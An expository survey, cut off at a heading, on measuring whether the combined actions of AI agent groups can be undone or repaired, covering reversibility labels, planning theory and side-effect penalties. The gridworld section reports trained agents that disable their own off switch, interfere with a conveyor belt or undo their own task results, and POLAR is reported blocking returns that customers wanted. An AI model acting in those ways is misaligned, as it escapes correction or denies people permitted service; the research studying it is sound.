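# Measuring whether the joint actions of AI agent groups can be undone or repaired

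## What undoing and repairing mean when several agents act

The reversibility of an action is the extent to which someone can put back what the action changed. Its repairability is the extent to which people can reach a state they accept, whether or not it is the old one, and how much money and time that takes. Database researchers were already working in the 1980s on long transactions that a program could offset but not truly undo. Both properties matter for AI agents because agents now change files, send messages and move money with little supervision. They are harder to assess when several agents change the same systems, since people may be able to undo each step on its own but not the combined result.

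### Agents, states and joint actions

In most current writing, an AI agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) connected to software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, carries it out, observes the outcome and plans again. The agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as search a database or issue a payment.

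The state of a system is everything about it that matters at a given moment, including account balances, the contents of files, the messages in an inbox, and what people have read and now believe. An action turns one state into another. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's instructions while it works, distinguishes the agent's own context from the state of the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting off its latest part, but can only partly roll back the outside world, depending on what the agent did there. For example, deleting a conversation does not bring back money the agent sent during it.

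A joint action is the combined actions of two or more agents on a shared environment, whether simultaneous or interleaved. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) models agents numbered 1 to N, each of which receives its own observation and chooses actions by its own policy. In this model, the agents may take turns or influence one another only through their effects on the environment. If agent i takes action aᵢ, the joint action is the list a = (a₁, …, a_N), which changes the environment from state s to state s′. If the actions interleave, the description must also include their order.

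Some groups of agents are designed to work together. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists agents that work one after another, agents under a supervising agent, and "swarms" that work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Agents can also act jointly without being designed to. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, apart from coding tools that start several workers in parallel. But agents serving different employees could still work in the same documents, calendars and code, and nobody may have thought of their separate edits as one action.

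### A mistaken refund

Suppose an online shop runs three agents, and a customer writes that her parcel never came. The first agent reads the tracking record of a different order, concludes that she is right and refunds $120 to her card. The second emails her to confirm the refund. The third records the refund in the accounts, closes the order and takes it off the list of cases awaiting review. The next morning a clerk discovers that the carrier had left the parcel with a neighbour, who gave it to the customer the same evening, so she has both the goods and the money.

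The accounts are the easiest part to restore. The shop owns them, and if it kept the old entries, the clerk can put them back exactly. But a colleague has posted forty other entries since, and if the clerk loads last night's copy of the whole ledger, those forty disappear. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of how far people can reverse the actions of AI agents, reports the same result in tests with text files. Putting back the saved version removed the agent's edit but also erased a later edit by someone else. *Later work* means legitimate changes made after the action that is to be undone.

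The clerk may have little or no time to undo the payment. The help page *Canceling a refund*, from the payment company Stripe, gives merchants "a very short window" to cancel a refund they have sent. Another payment company, Checkout.com, doesn't allow cancellation. According to its page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, Checkout.com may be able to reverse the refund itself, and if it cannot, the merchant may charge the card again after telling the customer. The card might by then refuse the new charge. If the charge went through, it would restore the shop's balance but leave the customer with a debit she had not expected.

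The clerk can send a correction to the email, which may change what the customer believes from now on, but it cannot undo her having read the first message. If she ordered a replacement elsewhere because of that message, the shop can only explain what happened and perhaps offer her compensation.

### Restoration, compensation and repair

Restoration means returning the affected state to what it was before the action. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the prior state, the party undoing the action must already have the power to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first requirement. In the refund case, the ledger entries can meet all three if nobody outside the shop has relied on them, but the email fails the third as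 soon as the customer opens it.

Compensation is a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the exact earlier state. The second card charge is one example. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from an agent's actions in graphical interfaces, gives another example, a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi count an effect as compensable only if the cost is bounded and knowable in advance and the responsible party accepts the remaining difference.

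Repair is the wider term. It means bringing the affected state to one that people accept, by restoration, compensation or rebuilding. The clerk would have to rebuild the ledger from receipts, for example, if no copy existed. Repair is partly a social matter because it depends on acceptance. If the shop charges the card again and the customer disputes the charge, the shop has compensated itself, but this isn't a repair because the customer doesn't accept the result. The shop might instead decide that $120 is not worth a dispute, correct the accounts and let the customer keep the money. Everyone could accept that state, even though the largest effect of the mistake would remain.

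An effect is irreversible if the named party cannot restore what it changed with the means and time available to it. Some of the literature calls fewer effects irreversible. *Revisable by Design* uses the word only for actions that are impossible or prohibitively costly to compensate for, and Waghmare and Sufi also put compensable actions in a separate class, one of five grades running from no effect to irreversible. A refund that the shop can no longer cancel but can offset with a new charge is irreversible under the definition given here, though quite possibly repairable, while under theirs it need not be irreversible.

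*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) uses "reversible" in a different sense from those above. It calls a multi-agent system reversible if a supervisor can withdraw one of the group's capabilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation under new authority. This definition concerns what the group can still do, and the paper notes that the effects of what it has already done may persist.

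### What a claim of reversibility has to declare

"The refund can be undone" is neither true nor false until four things are declared: who would undo it, by what means, within what time, and how much of the aftermath counts. The actor and the time limit come from Shi and DiFranzo (2026), who ask of any consequential action in *When Agents Act Unwatched* what can be undone, paused, compensated for or repaired, "by whom, and within what time". The means and the scope come from Waghmare and Sufi, who tie each of their classes to a declared environment and to the authority and recovery interfaces that a particular actor already has.

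Stripe's rules show how much the first three matter, because whether a card refund can be canceled depends on the person, the tool and the time. A person using the company's web dashboard can cancel a card refund if she is quick enough and if the refund did not go through as a reversal of the original charge. According to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, the reference page for developers, software can cancel a refund only while it has the status "requires_action", which arises only with payment methods that need something from the customer. So an agent that can issue a card refund through the programming interface may have no way to cancel it, while a clerk in the same shop can cancel it from the dashboard, though perhaps not an hour later.

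The remaining declaration is the recovery boundary, which is the set of states and consequences that the claim covers. If the boundary includes only the shop's ledger, the accounting agent's work is fully reversible. If it also includes the customer's bank account, restoration depends on the payment company, and if it includes what the customer knows, restoration is impossible. None of these boundaries is wrong, but a score computed for the narrowest one doesn't show whether everything in the widest can be restored. Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command that ran, since reverting a file does not retract a release that other people have already downloaded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several technical recovery systems built for agents and concludes that each makes its boundary explicit, but none removes the need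 to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

Public documentation seldom supplies this information. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agent systems. Traces of what the agent had done were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 2 described a clear route to recovery, and another 38 described recovery partially. They chose the documents for their detail, and one person did most of the coding. The systems may also have safeguards that their makers did not describe, so the counts measure what an outsider can find out. Even so, anyone who scores a system's reversibility from its published description will usually have to guess at some of the declarations.

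### Reversibility, harm and permission

Whether people can undo an action, how much harm it does and whether anyone authorised it are separate questions, although they often arise together. IMDA lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a risk factor, along with the range of actions the agent can take and its degree of autonomy. It advises human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and the "or" is needed because an action can be one without being the other.

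Suppose an agent at a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account on a Friday and a clerk unfreezes it on Monday. The account is exactly as it was, but the customer could not pay for anything all weekend. Drawing a boundary narrow enough to make the freeze reversible does not make that harmless. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action people can later compensate for may already have done serious damage, so they do not accept reversibility as a substitute for severity or authorisation.

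Irreversible actions are often harmless or even wanted. A customer who asks a company to erase her personal data wants a deletion that nobody can reverse. Most irreversible actions are probably routine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic rated the risk of the calls separately, on a scale from 1 to 10. A language model made both judgements, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, so the percentage is rough.

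Authorisation concerns whether an agent had a mandate for its action. Reid and colleagues treat it as a separate governance practice, which ensures that each agent acts on behalf of someone entitled to direct it. In the refund case, the shop may well have allowed its agent to refund up to $200, in which case the refund was authorised even though it was a mistake. Had the limit been $100, the same refund would have been unauthorised, but no harder or easier to reverse. A score that mixed the three quantities would rise and fall for reasons unrelated to recovery, and an operator who saw a bad score would not know whether to take more backups, lower the stakes or tighten the permissions.

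### The measurement task

The task is to score a group's combined effect, before or after it occurs, in a way that predicts whether people could undo or repair it. For illustration, the score can be written as a function of the old state s, the joint action a, the new state s′ and the four declarations (a party p, its means m, a time limit t and a boundary B). No standard metric of this kind appears to exist for groups of agents, but one might be built from published measures for single actions and single agents.

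A score computed before a joint action can be used to stop the action or send it to a person for approval, but computing it requires a forecast of s′, including details such as how soon the customer will read her email. After the action, at least part of the new state can be inspected, and people can use the score to decide what to attend to first and to estimate how long they have. In both cases the score is a prediction, so it can be tested. On one simple reading, used here for illustration, if a method gives many joint actions a reversibility of 0.9, the named party should succeed in restoring the earlier state in about nine of every ten.

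Repair needs its own score, which includes what the repair requires and how long it takes. Averaging it with the chance of full restoration would produce a number that describes neither. In the refund case, if the boundary includes what the customer has read, the chance of full restoration is zero by the time the clerk looks, while repair might take half an hour of work and the customer's agreement.

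A group score that adds up or averages the scores for each agent's action would miss what went wrong in the refund case. Taken alone, the refund is something a clerk could cancel if she acted at once, the email is irreversible but matters little, and the accounting update changes the shop's own records, which anyone with a backup can restore. But the accounting agent also took the order off the review list, so the clerk found the mistake only the next morning, when it was too late to cancel the refund. Meanwhile, the email had given the customer every reason to treat the money as hers. Putting the order back on the list does not restore the chance to cancel. This extra irreversibility, which does not appear when each agent's action is scored alone, is the interaction effect.

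Reid and colleagues argue that failures in multi-agent systems cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents. Han and Boyle give an example involving permissions. A supervisor at a delivery company has closed a region, but one agent has kept an old route plan, another still has the right to dispatch vehicles, and a third can repair the connection between them. Each agent passes its own permission check, yet together they can send vehicles into the closed region. This thought experiment shows that such gaps are possible, but not how often they occur. Existing usage data doesn't show this either. Anthropic had to judge each call separately and could not reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences, so its figure of 0.8% is not an upper limit on the share of joint results that nobody can undo.

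## Labelling single actions by how far they can be undone

The simplest input to a group score is a label on each tool call, such as "restorable" or "irreversible". Software can look up the label before the call runs, and an operator can read it without training. The exact definition of undoing an action comes from automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

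### Reversibility in classical planning

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it adds or deletes. Taking action a in state s produces the state a(s). The action is reversible in s if some sequence of further actions π leads back to s, so that π(a(s)) = s. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposed a broad version of this definition and a stricter property, uniform reversibility, which requires one fixed "reverse plan" to work no matter which state the action was taken in. If the reverse plan can be any length, deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as planning, and no known method solves planning problems quickly in every case.

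Planning researchers also distinguish an action schema, such as "load a package onto a truck", from a concrete action that names the package and the truck, much as a tool differs from a single call to it. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues note in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026) that "unload" reverses "load" for any package and truck, as long as both actions involve the same package, truck and location. When a reversal holds for the whole schema in this way, one label can cover every call.

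However, a single reverse plan works in every state only if the action and every step of the plan involve only facts that the action's precondition already fixes. For example, a shop's tool might set an order to "closed" regardless of its previous status. An open order and a disputed order would both end up closed, and no fixed plan could restore each order's previous status. Someone has to record the status before the call. A label on the tool alone therefore can't show whether the change is restorable, because that depends on the call and the record.

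Many actions also have more than one possible outcome, and *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to them. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has at least one path back that might succeed, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees the return. The guarantee assumes fairness, meaning that an action repeated forever will eventually produce each of its outcomes.

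Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add the cost of returning to the earlier state. In their example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can be reversed at a cost of at most 1. After placing an order, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart for 3 if the item has not shipped. If it has shipped, the agent must return it before searching again and putting it back in the cart, which costs 12 in total. The item may also sell out before it reaches the cart, so the agent may have to search and try again any number of times, and the worst-case cost of reversing an order has no limit. Both actions would count as reversible under a yes/no label. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking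 an action if the worst-case cost of reversing it has no acceptable limit.

### Two labelling schemes for agents

Waghmare and Sufi define five Reversibility Classes, numbered R0 to R4. *Revisable by Design* has four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The table shows roughly how the two sets correspond.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy for the agent | Nearest class in *Revisable by Design* |
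|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within the declared boundary | Act | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements for exact restoration hold (a full record, the power to write it back, no outside observer) | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Compensable |
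| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also takes in changes to access and availability | Ask every time | None |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone | Irreversible |

In its text and examples, *Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" for an action that leaves the world unchanged, such as reading a file. The name is unfortunate because programmers use it for an operation that has the same result whether it runs once or twice, which is also what the paper's formula expresses. Deleting a file is idempotent in the programmers' sense, but it changes the world.

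The schemes label some ordinary actions differently. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. In the refund case, the shop's email to its customer would get a middle label under the first scheme and the worst label under the second.

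Waghmare and Sufi label individual calls rather than whole tools where they can. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and rules then lower the class for narrower forms of the call. If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the worst one. An unclassified tool counts as R4. The rules have to be strict. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT looks like a read, but it can call a function that changes data.

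### How far the labels agree with other judgements

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These labels are draft judgements that they wrote and audited with the help of AI, not results from trying to undo calls.

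To check the drafts, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry for 75, was higher (less reversible) for 67 and lower for 6. The two researchers rightly do not treat the 51% agreement as a measure of accuracy. Sufi is a co-author, and for 139 of the ratings he approved proposals from an AI system in batches. Some of those proposals contained mistakes. Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or who would carry out the recovery, so neither rating is necessarily wrong.

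The sample also over-represents the difficult classes, since it includes every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting the results by each class's share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%, mostly because nearly everyone can agree on what a read-only tool does. The R1 result is more telling, because R1 is the only class for changes that can be reversed exactly, and a group score would depend on it heavily. Of the 31 tools the registry calls restorable, Sufi kept the label for one and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible.

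A second comparison used hints that tool makers publish through MCP, which state whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and could compare 481 tools with the registry. The classes differed for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Of the 118, 13 were compensable tools, which were bound to differ because no combination of hints translates to R2. If an operator requires approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry would change the decision for 61 tools. The registry is itself a draft and nobody has established the correct answers, so again these differences can't be read as an error rate.

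Both comparisons show that two careful sources can label the same tool differently. Even when sources agree on a label, it may hold only under conditions it doesn't state, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they tried some of the documented undo procedures.

### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* uses the labels to calculate one number for a whole task, the reversibility ratio ρ. This is the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and an operator can calculate it before the agent acts. Suppose a shop gives its agent ten tools. Five only look things up, two edit internal records and keep the old version, two send emails and refunds, and one permanently erases customer data. Only the lookup and editing tools count as idempotent or reversible, so ρ is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

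The paper then claims that in a run of n actions the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least (1 − ρ) × n, which is 3.6 for these ten tools and a run of twelve actions. But ρ depends only on which tools are available, not on how often the agent uses each one. An agent that looks things up ten times, issues one refund and sends one email takes only two such actions, while an agent with the same tools that sends twelve emails takes twelve. If q is the share of calls that go to compensable or irreversible tools, the expected number is q × n, and the claimed bound holds only if q is at least 1 − ρ. That would be true if the agent used all its tools equally often, but the paper doesn't state this assumption.

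The paper's own case study violates the bound. Its task has a ratio of 0.25, so at least 6.75 of the first nine actions should have an unavoidable cost. Only one of the nine is compensable, and the other eight are idempotent or reversible. This pattern is not specific to one run, because the benchmark puts the first compensable action at step nine in every scenario.

The number of such actions also doesn't determine the penalty, because the paper's main proposition applies one only when an action conflicts with what the user now wants. For example, if a customer asks for a different delivery date, the refund the agent has already made for another item can stand.

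A ratio based on calls instead of tools would avoid the first problem, but it requires usage records. Waghmare and Sufi provide some by replaying recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, to see where different approval rules would have interrupted the agent. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, 1,895 of the agent's 8,761 calls (22%) were writes. In the registry, 38% of tools do more than read. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks use different tools from those in the registry, but it illustrates how much the two shares can differ.

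### StreamBench

*Revisable by Design* tests its ideas on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks that take 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The experimenters varied the ratio by switching compensable and irreversible tools on or off. Right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user changes the request so that it conflicts with that action. For example, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner.

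The paper's method, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It undoes or compensates for everything from that action on, keeps the earlier work and replans the rest. The experimenters compared it with starting over completely, with telling the agent about the change but undoing nothing ("naive"), and with ignoring the change. An "oracle" agent, which knew the final request from the start, served as an upper limit. In the main experiment, the agent was the language model DeepSeek-V3, and another instance of DeepSeek rated each result from 1 to 5.

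Over 144 runs per method, the Absorber averaged 3.07 and a full restart 3.17, a difference within the range of chance. The Absorber threw away 0.78 completed actions per run and the restart 11.41. Saving work is therefore the method's clearest benefit. The ratings at each ratio say less for the theory that a lower ratio makes tasks harder to adapt:

| Method | ρ = 1.00 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.25 |
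|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Full restart | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Naive | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Ignore | 1.96 | 2.47 | 2.15 | 1.93 |

The Absorber does much better when every tool is idempotent or reversible than when some are not. As the share of such tools falls further, its distance from the oracle shrinks from 0.77 to 0.68 and then 0.44, although the theory predicts that it should grow. (The paper's text gives 0.87 for the lowest share, which doesn't match its table.) At the two lowest shares, an agent that undid nothing scored as well as the Absorber or slightly better. With a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07 and an agent that ignored the user's change scored 2.08.

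StreamBench's labels are also correct by construction, because its designers wrote the simulated tools and assigned their classes. The experiment therefore tests what an agent can do with correct labels, but not whether anyone could label real tools that well.

### Searching for an inverse before the call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system of the same name that looks for a way back before it lets a call through. A person first writes down, for each tool that changes something, how its effect can be undone. There are five possibilities:

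- Another tool is its exact inverse. The score is w, a number up to 1 for how confident the writer is.
- The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds. The score is w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- Another tool compensates for it at a loss. The score is w × (1 − loss).
- The tool uses up something that nobody can replace. The score is 0.
- The tool has an effect on the outside world, such as a message. The score is 0.

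When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR goes through them from last to first, looks up an undo step for each and checks the conditions against the current state of the database. A complete sequence of undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if there is no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a hypothetical compensation with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. The scale is coarse in practice, as the 979 sequences that passed in one set of runs had only four different scores.

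POLAR does not run the undo sequence or simulate the state after the call. The sequence is therefore a hypothesis about how to recover, and it can be wrong wherever the person who wrote the rules made a mistake.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, where agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They used six fairly small models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and method. POLAR raised the average task reward, which measures whether the agent did what the task required, in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. The strongest model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, scored lower with POLAR in all three domains, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. On those tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that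 the customer may well have asked for.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In a separate test with one small model, Kang and colleagues removed every undo rule except exact inverses. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so this version blocked nearly every change. It gained 0.087 over an agent without POLAR, while the full system gained 0.080. An agent that makes many mistakes may do better when it changes less. The reward also doesn't show whether POLAR prevented any harm, because nobody judged which blocked calls would have been harmful.

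### Combining labels for a group

Three simple ways to combine the labels of several agents' actions are an average, a minimum and a count. The average is the least informative. If nine agents take fully restorable actions, each labelled 1, and a tenth destroys the only copy of a contract, labelled 0, the average is 0.9 even though nobody can fully undo the group's actions.

A minimum would give that group a 0, which is right for full restoration. But it would also give 0 to any group that has sent a routine email, so an operator could not tell the two apart. Counts keep more detail. "Forty restorable actions, two compensable and one irreversible" gives the people on duty some idea of the work ahead, but does not show which action matters. For a single agent, Kang and colleagues combine a minimum and a sum. The weakest step determines whether a sequence is acceptable, and POLAR picks the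 acceptable sequence with the smallest total loss. A group score could do the same. However, adding losses or costs assumes that undoing one agent's action does not raise the cost of undoing another's.

If the scores are probabilities, the effect of assuming independence can be calculated. Suppose ten agents have each changed something, and the operator has a 95% chance of restoring each change. If the ten attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of restoring everything is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they all depend on the same backup and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 95%. If no two of them ever fail at the same time, it is 50%. In general, for N changes with chances p₁ to p_N, the chance of restoring all of them is at least 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest pᵢ. Using the minimum therefore gives the most optimistic value consistent with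 the labels.

These limits hold only if each pᵢ is the chance of restoring that change after all the agents have acted. The labels in this literature mostly describe a call by itself. Waghmare and Sufi tried one exception in their replay, a rule that raises a call to R4 if it could send data out and the agent has already read data in the same session, unless the operator has approved the destination. In 29 runs where they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, this rule would have required approval for that action every time. Requiring approval for every write would have caught 18. All 11 extra cases depend on treating retrieving a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

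The rule also covers only one session at a time. If one agent reads the data and another sends it from a separate session, the sending agent's call could keep its lower class. One agent's action can also remove another's chance of recovery, as when the accounting agent took the refund off the review list. The true chance of restoring everything can then fall below the lower limit calculated from the separate labels.

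## Scoring irreversibility by the states that can still be reached

A label on a tool call does not change when another agent later removes the means of undoing that call. An alternative is to score the state that the actions produced by which other states an agent could still reach from it. Researchers developed such measures for single agents and used them as penalties in training to discourage side effects, which are changes that the agent's task does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed relative reachability, and two related measures had appeared by 2020.

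### Markov decision processes

All of these measures model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects recovery, such as whether a backup exists.

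A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

To discourage side effects, the designer subtracts a penalty from the task reward r, so the agent receives r − β × d(s; b). Here s is the state the agent has produced, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. They also treated the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, which let them test each one.

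### Reachability and the hundred vases

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum selects the best policy. If the agent never arrives, γ^N counts as 0. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can certainly restore a file in three steps. The reachability of the old state is then 0.73. If the attempt works only half the time and a failure is final, it is 0.36.

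With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y, so it can serve as a chance of restoration. With γ < 1, R also depends on speed, so a slow but certain restoration can score the same as a quick one that often fails. For a claim with a deadline, one could instead use the highest probability of reaching y within t steps, though this is an illustration and not one of the published measures.

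The simplest deviation measure is unreachability:

d_UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

If b is the state before the action and γ is 1, this measure is the chance that even the best policy fails to restore b. It equals its maximum of 1 whenever the agent cannot return to b, no matter how much the agent has changed. A robot therefore scores 1 whether it has broken one vase beyond repair or a hundred, so after it breaks the first, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest.

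Relative reachability replaces the single target b with every state there is. It is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and x runs through all of them. For illustration, take a room with three vases that a robot can break but not mend, and ignore where the robot stands. Each vase is either intact or broken, which makes eight states. In the baseline all three are intact, and the robot can still reach all eight.

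| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Relative reachability rises with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Breaking k vases scores 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so in a room with a hundred vases, breaking one scores 0.5 and breaking all of them scores almost 1. The score ranks outcomes correctly, which may be enough to steer a robot, but anyone who read it as an amount of damage would conclude that breaking a hundred vases is only about twice as bad as breaking one.

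### Attainable utility

Alexander Turner and other researchers built on relative reachability in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Instead of asking which states the agent can reach, the designer picks a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals that the agent isn't actually pursuing, and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve them has changed. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the deviation is

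d_AU(s; b) = (1/|𝓡|) × Σᵣ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s)|

where Vᵣ(s) is the largest discounted total of reward r that the agent could collect from state s. If there is one reward function for each state, worth 1 on arrival, Vᵣ is essentially reachability again.

The vertical bars mean that attainable utility counts gains as well as losses (an "absolute" difference), while relative reachability, as defined above, counts only losses (a "truncated" difference). Attainable utility therefore measures changes in ability more than it measures irreversibility. Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in a vase and opening a locked cupboard. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the first from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the second at 0.2, for an average deviation of 0.45. Picking up the cupboard key raises the second from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the first unchanged, for an average deviation of 0.3, even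 though the robot can put the key back.

Penalizing gains as well as losses can be useful in training. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. When outcomes were compared with the agent doing nothing, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. However, penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

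### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein made this comparison earlier in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), where inaction means that nobody ever switched the system on. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its actions so far except the last one.

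Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent loses reward when the person eats the sushi, because every state with uneaten sushi becomes unreachable. It therefore knocks the dish off the belt, which they call interference. An office agent with the same penalty would have a reason to stop a colleague from erasing a customer's data, even when the customer had requested it.

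The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it introduces an incentive for the agent to undo the effects of its task after completing it, which is called offsetting. In the vase gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the rescued vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent can therefore collect its reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Similarly, an agent that has paid a customer a refund she was owed might later charge her card again, because without the agent she would never have received the money.

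Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. After it has lifted the vase off the belt, an intact vase is the default, so there is nothing to offset. But if the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks several steps later. By then the default also includes the broken vase, so the agent is not penalized for it. To catch such delayed effects, the designer simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations inaction rollouts.

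A third gridworld tests whether a measure accounts for the size of an effect. A box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent cannot return to the exact starting state either way, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in all three worlds with every combination of baseline and measure, with and without discounting, and with both truncated and absolute differences. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning did not converge. The table lists the worlds in which each combination produced the unwanted behaviour.

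| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless undiscounted and truncated | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase (the truncated version only some of the time) | None |

Each combination's score is the best from eight values of the penalty weight β, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failures. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is ideal behaviour, so the penalties themselves caused the interference and offsetting. Unreachability passed the sushi test under the starting-state baseline only by accident. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state, and the penalty is always 1 whether or not it interferes.

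These are tests of incentives, and scoring a finished action is a slightly different problem. The starting state is the right comparison for restoration, but a score based on it also includes everything that other people and agents changed in the meantime. A score based on the inaction baseline leaves out those changes and is closer to the agent's own contribution, but it also counts the intended result as a deviation.

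### Future tasks and the open door

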